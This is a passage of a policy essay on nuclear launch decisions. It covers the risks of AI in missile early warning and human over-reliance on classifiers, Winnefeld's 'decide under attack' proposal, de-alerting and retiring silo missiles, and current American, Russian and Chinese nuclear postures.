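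None of the rules would clearly forbid this, because a person decided to use nuclear weapons, people carried out the decision, and an officer helped inform the president. But if the software was wrong, nobody in the chain could have noticed.

The president in this example still controls whether the missiles leave. That matters because a frightened or doubtful president can refuse to launch, and a computer with launch authority could not. But controlling the launch is different from controlling the judgement that an attack is under way. If presidents always accept the software's assessment, their approval prevents no mistakes. If they refuse at random half the time, they halve the number of mistaken launches but also refuse half the time when the attack is real. They can tell true warnings from false ones better than the software only if they have information that it lacks or has misused.

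No president has ever been able to check a warning personally. If Carter had come to the telephone in 1980, he would have relied on officers who relied on equipment. But those officers could check the equipment against other sources and tell him what they had found. AI would weaken human control if it took that ability away from them, but could strengthen it by quickly showing them which sensors disagreed.

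Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up. Kimball makes the related point that if software drafts the list of strikes, a president could choose freely among options that nobody had time to examine.

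A stricter rule could require a second team to judge the raw satellite and radar data before seeing the software's conclusion. The president would then hear both judgements, and a disagreement would be a clear reason to doubt the warning. This would require more staff and possibly another minute or two, and the second team could make the same mistake as the software if both received the same corrupted data. But inspectors could test whether a command centre followed this rule, which is hard to do with a requirement as vague as keeping a "human in the loop".

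Agahi cites a recent conventional strike as a warning about unchecked assessments. On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military used AI in the war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, but this does not establish that AI selected the school or that anyone relied on an AI assessment when approving the strike. Until investigators establish what part AI played, if any, Minab is poor evidence about how people use it. The Patriot losses of 2003 are better evidence that crews can trust a wrong classification when they have few ways to check it.

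### Are human leaders the greater danger?

The article in AI Frontiers argues that researchers worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. According to the article, the language-model wargames are misleading because no real leader would give a model that decision or follow its advice against their own judgement. Leaders are confident and want to keep power, and in China only Xi can authorise a launch. Armed forces also have little need for AI in a nuclear strike. They want it for finding small moving targets and striking them repeatedly, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

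It also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. That is some evidence of Chinese priorities, but the study covered only published requests, and a government would probably not publish requests for its most sensitive nuclear projects.

On this view, AI makes nuclear war more likely through its effects on people. Governments may spend more on AI because they fear falling permanently behind, and feel less safe when their rivals do the same. Leaders may misjudge what their own AI can do, or act on forged images. AI also helps guide weapons that manoeuvre around sensors. According to the article, these weapons could cut the time available for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

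The last claim is too simple for long-range gliders. Satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that launches one, and O'Brien pointed out that Avangard takes longer to arrive than an ordinary missile. But a glider can shorten the time between radar detection and impact, because it flies lower and stays hidden behind the horizon for longer. A president might therefore hear of the launch just as early but receive radar confirmation much later, or not know until late where the weapon was going.

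The article is persuasive on whether leaders would hand over launch authority, but less so as a reason not to worry about AI in early warning. A confident president might ignore a chatbot's advice about whether to retaliate, but could not personally judge whether 300 missiles had left their silos. The president might not even know that a classifier had produced the figure in the briefing. If that figure were wrong and the president retaliated, a human leader would have started the war, as the article predicts, but because of an AI error.

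Nobody has a good estimate of the danger from software errors or from human errors, so there is little point in ranking them. A second source of data and an explicit option to wait would help a president whether the original mistake came from software or from a frightened officer.

### Tests and fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of a country's nuclear systems, meant to find ways an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorized person could cause a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear states to conduct these reviews and to include AI in them. Williams notes that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that testers can adequately validate them. Those assumptions may not hold for AI. She adds that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators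 do not understand advanced AI.

A review of warning software would need to follow each signal from the sensor to the president. Reviewers could check whether satellite and radar data pass through the same program at any point, because if they do, the two-sensor rule offers less protection than it appears to. They could also switch the software off during an exercise to see whether officers could still do the work. Such a review before 1980 might well have found that NORAD could not see the messages it was sending.

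The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) presents similar ideas from a meeting of more than 60 specialists. Participants identified eight areas where AI could enter nuclear work, from research and maintenance to planning and directing forces. They rated the risk as fairly low for research and potentially extreme for decision support. One resulting policy option was a special testing system for nuclear uses of AI, which would cover deliberate deception and how well people and software perform together. Another was to start with safer uses such as maintenance, while preventing the gradual spread of the same tools to more sensitive work.

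Testing people and software together is essential, because good software can make a team worse. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of false warnings, and officers working without it catch 90 percent. If the officers rely on the classifier and stop checking, the team will also catch 95 percent. If they keep checking and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the team could catch up to 99.5 percent. If they accept the software's mistakes but overrule some of its correct answers, the team could do worse than either alone. Testing only the software would give a score of 95 percent in all three cases.

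The House's defence bill would set up a programme to report and correct AI failures across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Reports of small errors could help reviewers notice a pattern before it caused a serious alarm. The bill would also create a process for approving and deploying AI models faster. New versions of warning software could then arrive before reviewers had finished checking the old ones.

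Even a thorough American review could not show whether Russian or Chinese software was safe. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Each nuclear state could, for example, promise to keep one warning channel free of machine learning and to have a separate crew judge its data. States would struggle to verify these promises, because no government wants foreign inspectors inside its warning centres. But each would have reason to keep its promise even if the others cheated, since a false alarm in its own system could lead it to start a war by mistake.

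## Postponing the decision until the facts are known

A rule that a person must approve a nuclear launch gives little protection if that person has seven minutes and no way to check the warning. Several proposals would let the president wait for hours, long enough to see whether any warheads land. The argument for waiting starts from three claims: warnings can be false, a few minutes are too short for enough independent checks, and forces that survive an attack can retaliate later. If all three are true, a leader does not have to decide before the warheads are due to land.

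That conclusion also requires that someone with authority can still send orders to the surviving forces after a real attack. Its supporters do not always mention this condition.

### Which countries could afford to wait

Any country whose leaders would act on sensor data can receive a false warning. Sensors may also correctly detect a missile that is not part of an attack. Montoya and Kemp point out in *Launch Under Attack* that sensors cannot detect whether a missile's warheads are armed. Russia test-fires unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps nuclear missiles in silos, so a missile launched from there by accident might be unarmed. In the United States, a guidance computer wrongly signalled in January 1984 that a Minuteman missile was beginning its launch sequence, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later said there had been no real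 risk.

A few minutes is too little time to recognize some false alarms, but not all. It was enough in 1979 and 1980, when the sensors were working, but may not be when a sensor is wrong or has detected a harmless rocket. Indian and Pakistani leaders would have too little time for almost any check.

The strongest argument for waiting is that a country's forces can survive an attack. This applies to the United States, and also to Britain and France, which have submarines at sea and no silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues judge Russian and Chinese forces survivable enough that an American first strike could not reliably prevent heavy retaliation. Russia and China keep most of their mobile missiles and submarines in garrison or in port in peacetime, which exposes them to a surprise attack but also suggests that their leaders do not expect one.

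North Korea is in a weaker position. Chambers and colleagues write that if a war escalated, the United States might try to destroy as much of North Korea's nuclear force as possible, which gives North Korean leaders a reason to fire early. Albertson, Amato and colleagues report in *Strategy for a new nuclear age* that Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons during the crisis with India in May 2025. Such a body can at least deliberate in the days before any missile is in flight.

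### How many American silo missiles would survive

Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, running each version 10,000 times. They assumed that every Russian missile worked and that no explosion disrupted the other incoming warheads. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it used every deployed ballistic missile. In these simulations, raising the attack from 400 warheads to 1,386 destroyed only about 100 more silos.

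They also argue that the surviving missiles would be enough. If the United States launched all 400 missiles on warning, they estimate that it would aim 300 at Russian missiles, bombers and submarine bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, those 300 would have little left to hit, and 102 missiles would remain for the other targets. William Odom made a similar point while working at the White House in 1979, objecting in a memo that the National Security Archive (2019) published that a rapid launch would strike "empty Soviet silos".

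That comparison works only for an all-out attack. If Russia fired one warhead at each silo, it would keep most of its force, and many of the 300 targets would still matter. In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, Adam Lowther, who also proposed an American "dead hand", and Derek Williams object that they expect Russia to build up its arsenal before attacking. No treaty now prevents this, since New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The simulations suggest that Russia would gain less and less from extra warheads, but they do not cover a larger arsenal or much more accurate missiles. Even if Russia had both, the American submarines at sea would remain.

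### Deciding under attack

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes a policy he calls "decide under attack" as an alternative to launching at once or doing nothing. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and was later vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

During the warning, the president would order retaliation to begin a few hours later. The order would cover submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off in time and any silo missiles that survived. If no attack came, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order when the delay ended. A president who was certain the attack was real could still launch immediately.

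| President's choice during the warning | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation that nobody can change | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Give no order | Retaliation only if the president or a successor can still order it | A close call |
| Order a delayed response | Retaliation that a surviving president can change | The president cancels the order |

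Winnefeld does not specify what evidence should lead a president to cancel. Falcone and colleagues, who would replace launch under attack with this approach, suggest waiting until more sensors agree or until officials confirm that weapons have hit. Most false alarms would end within half an hour of the supposed launch, because nothing would have landed. In a real attack, officials could use the remaining hours to learn who had fired and how much damage the weapons had done.

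Delay is riskier for silo missiles than for submarines, because an enemy could fire again at the silos it had missed. It would make sense to hold the silo missiles only until sensors confirmed nuclear explosions, and to let the submarines wait longer.

The president needs a working link to the forces to send the delayed order before the warheads are due, and again during the delay to cancel it. The plan's main strength is that when the warning is false, which is when cancelling matters most, no warheads have damaged the link. Because American launch messages carry the codes that unlock the weapons, a submarine crew with a delayed order could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed the government. The drawback is that crews would hold usable codes for hours.

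Cancelling is harder than launching in one respect, because the cancellation must reach every crew. If eight submarines have received the order and each has a 99.9 percent chance of receiving the cancellation, there is a 0.8 percent chance that at least one misses it. Repeating the message for several hours would reduce this risk. But submarines avoid transmitting because a signal can give away their position, so commanders might not know which crews had received the message.

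Winnefeld calls the remaining risk "extremely remote", but he counts only cases in which a false warning and a launch order coincide with either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the president's incapacity when no successor is available. Chambers and colleagues think an American president would most likely consider nuclear weapons well into a conventional war, with satellites and communications already under attack. A false warning and a broken link would then be much more likely to coincide. Falcone and colleagues consider an adversary who deliberately feeds a convincing false signal into several systems and then cuts communications. They reply that other means of communication would still work, since no nuclear attack had taken place. That is less reassuring for submerged submarines, which are harder to reach than silo crews.

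Even with these weaknesses, the plan could greatly reduce the risk of accidental war. In the earlier example, a confirmed alarm in a crisis was 82 percent likely to be real, so a president who launched at once had an 18 percent chance of starting a war by mistake. If the president ordered a delayed response and one cancellation in 100 failed, the chance would be 0.18 percent. Some of this gain would disappear if presidents gave delayed orders more readily than irreversible ones. If they gave delayed orders after ten times as many false alarms, the risk would fall by a factor of ten instead of 100.

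In a safer version, crews would fire only if they received another order after the attack. A missed message could then not start a war, but there might be nobody alive to send the order.

### What other measures would add

| Measure | Time gained for the decision |
|---|---|
| Better sensors for long-range missiles | Seconds or a few minutes |
| Decide under attack | A few hours |
| Renouncing launch on warning | Until the warheads land, and as long afterwards as command survives |
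| Taking missiles off alert | The hours or days that crews need to make them ready again |
| Retiring silo missiles | Hours or days, if command survives |
| Hardening and dispersing command | Little before impact, but hours or days afterwards |
| Exchanging launch data | None, though it could settle some false alarms sooner |
| Required consultation | Hours or days when use is not urgent, and none during an attack |

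A president could renounce launch on warning immediately, without new equipment. Montoya and Kemp recommend waiting until sensors confirm a nuclear explosion, and note that launching earlier would not reduce the number of warheads landing on the United States. Three former STRATCOM commanders, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have also argued for abandoning launch under attack.

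No foreign government could verify the promise to wait, and a frightened president could break it while the missiles were still ready to launch. But the main benefit does not depend on Russia believing the promise, because an American president who waits is less likely to start a war by mistake. Chambers and colleagues consider changing the policy secretly while staying ambiguous in public, but warn that adversaries might find out. Montoya and Kemp add that a later president could restore the old policy if submarines or silos became more vulnerable.

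**Taking missiles off alert** means making a physical change, such as removing a component, so that nobody can launch them for hours or days. This would hold back a panicking president as well as a careful one. The best-known objection is that a crisis would start a race to put the missiles back on alert, with each side tempted to attack before the other finished. The Obama administration rejected the idea for this reason in its 2010 nuclear review, and Chambers and colleagues agree. They add that the race would bring nuclear weapons into a crisis earlier, and that crews who seldom practised launching would make more mistakes.

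The race is dangerous only if a country could gain by striking early. Russia could not escape retaliation by destroying American silos before crews had restored the missiles, because American submarines would still be on alert at sea. The objection is stronger for Russia, which relies more heavily on land-based missiles. Chambers and colleagues say an agreement covering both countries would be much more attractive than a one-sided American step, but they doubt that Moscow would accept an agreement limited to land-based missiles.

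Such an agreement would be hard to verify. The other side can check a change only if it is visible, but then it will also see crews reversing the change in a crisis, which causes more alarm than reversing a hidden one.

Lowther and Williams also object that if the missiles stayed off alert for hours, Russia could fire at the silos, use satellites to see which had survived, and fire again. They apply this to any promise not to launch under attack, because they think only taking missiles off alert could make such a promise believable. But a president could keep the missiles ready, wait for the first explosions, and then launch the surviving missiles before Russia's next salvo landed. The objection is therefore much stronger against taking missiles off alert than against waiting.

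Retiring the silo missiles would remove most of the pressure to decide within seven minutes, because that pressure comes mostly from the fear of losing them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) calls the missiles outdated. Winnefeld would keep them in case a technical fault disabled other missiles or warheads, and to preserve the option of an immediate response. Chambers and colleagues add that an attacker now has to destroy hundreds of silos spread over thousands of square miles. Without the silos, an attacker would have far fewer targets.

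Lowther and Williams stress that submarines in port are easy to hit and that bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. Conventional cruise missiles could destroy both before any nuclear weapon exploded. But they accept that submarines are survivable once they reach the deep ocean, and Montoya and Kemp see no evidence that this is changing. Retirement would make the president's decision easier now but leave the country much more dependent on its submarines staying hidden. A mobile land missile would avoid this. The Obama administration considered one as a way to increase decision time but chose to replace the Minuteman instead. Chambers and colleagues mention the cost of moving missiles around the country and the political resistance to it.

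**Hardening and dispersing command.** More command posts, aircraft and communication routes could let leaders wait until after the impact to decide. Better sensors cannot lengthen a missile's flight, and Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection of a large missile attack would add only seconds or minutes. Hardening and dispersing command is the measure with the widest support. Chambers and colleagues give it priority, and Lowther and Williams want more deeply buried facilities, as well as mobile missiles and bombers spread across more bases. They agree with Montoya and Kemp that forces able to survive a first strike would be better than a plan that requires a quick decision.

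**Exchanging launch data.** Shared data would have helped the Russian radar crews in 1995, but it is less useful when one country suspects the other of attacking. A government that had launched its missiles would send false data showing no launch, so such data would be almost equally likely whether or not an attack was under way. Independent sensors avoid this problem. Chambers and colleagues mention a long-standing proposal for the United States to help Russia improve its own missile warning, which would let Russian officers check for themselves.

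**Requiring consultation.** Daniel Post, the former STRATCOM strike adviser, told NTI's *Risky Business* that procedures could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council when a decision is not urgent. He sees little benefit in sole authority in such cases. A decision to use nuclear weapons first would nearly always be one of them, and officials would have hours or days to object. The rule would not help when a false warning left seven minutes to decide, unless a policy of waiting had already removed the deadline. It would also need a clear test of urgency, because a president who wanted to avoid consultation could claim that time was short.

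Consultation is also weaker than a requirement for consent, since the president could listen to everyone and still proceed. American law names the defence secretary as the link between the president and the military commanders, but Blair points out that the law also lets the president direct otherwise. This presumably explains why the launch procedure skips the secretary.

### The case for being able to launch quickly

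Chambers and colleagues give the fullest defence of a fast launch. In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, they interviewed 33 specialists and ran two tabletop exercises. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

Chambers and colleagues consider the most likely situation to be a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. Russia, for example, might use one in the Baltic states, hoping that NATO would argue while Russian troops secured their gains. A fairly quick nuclear reply might persuade the enemy not to use another and reassure American allies, which they call restoring deterrence. They expect the president to have hours or days to decide. This is a good argument for having forces ready and advisers who have practised, but a poor one for launching on warning, because the explosion has already shown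 that the attack is real.

A president might also want to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons before it could fire them. Chambers and colleagues think North Korea is the most likely target. They also imagine a war in which Russian or Chinese weapons have already killed millions of Americans and more strikes seem certain. Waiting in such a war could lead to many deaths, and some ways of taking missiles off alert could prevent a timely strike. But signs that an enemy is preparing to launch are usually more ambiguous than a launch that satellites and radar have detected, and a mistaken strike could cause the attack it was meant to prevent. The argument for striking quickly is much stronger after an enemy has used nuclear weapons than before.

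The third situation is a massive attack on the silos or the command system, which Chambers and colleagues call the most dangerous of the three but the least likely. For this case they rely on the familiar argument, shared by Lowther and Williams, that an attacker cannot count on destroying missiles that may already have left their silos.

Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so a readiness to launch early makes nuclear use more likely only after false alarms. This overstates the case, because a president who expected another Russian salvo might hesitate to retaliate, and Russia might count on that. But Russia would be taking an enormous risk, since the United States has about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles alone. Merely keeping the American missiles ready would also preserve Russia's uncertainty.

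Chambers and colleagues also worry that a president will fail to act in time because the evidence is unclear. Winnefeld designed his plan partly to address this problem, since a president can give a delayed order without being sure. The objections from Chambers and colleagues apply mainly to giving up the ability to launch quickly, which Winnefeld would keep.

The danger that the leader dies before deciding is harder to remove. Winnefeld's plan works if the president receives a warning and has time to give the delayed order. If a stealthy cruise missile reaches Washington undetected, the president can't give any order, delayed or immediate. Officers would then have to find and brief a successor. Earlier detection could give the president a few minutes to escape. Authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons would reduce the danger further, but it would also allow more people to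 start a nuclear war.

### What governments say now

The last formal American nuclear review, in 2022, said the country keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. The Trump administration has not published a replacement. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal review and thought the policy from Donald Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

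By August the Pentagon was nevertheless conducting a less formal review. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby described part of it as a "relook at the employment guidance", the instructions for planning nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Colby wants to put less emphasis on limiting damage by destroying an enemy's weapons. This change would weaken one of the three arguments for a fast launch, but it would not by itself change the procedure after a missile warning. The Pentagon must report to Congress before new guidance takes effect, but Liang and Flatoff (2026) warn that its description of any changes may be muted.

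Russia's current published policy, from 2024, allows launch on warning. In a November 2025 white paper, China reaffirmed its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* reports that China is developing faster warning and command systems, which outside analysts say could support launch on warning for its silo missiles. The Pentagon estimates that China has about 600 warheads and will have roughly 1,000 by 2030.

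The promise and the new systems are compatible, because a country that launches after detecting an attack can say that the enemy went first. But if China launched on a false warning, it would break its promise without meaning to. The new systems may soon allow China to launch on warning, but they don't show that its leaders have decided to do so. The leaders could instead use warning from the same satellites to move mobile missiles out of danger and then wait.

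Some arrangements for announcing launches remain. The 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. It is separate from New START, so it did not end when that treaty expired in February 2026. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep following the agreement, but it is unclear how reliably both sides have done so since the treaty expired. India and Pakistan have had their own agreement on missile tests since 2005. In 2000, the United States and Russia signed a more ambitious plan for their officers to share warning data at a centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.
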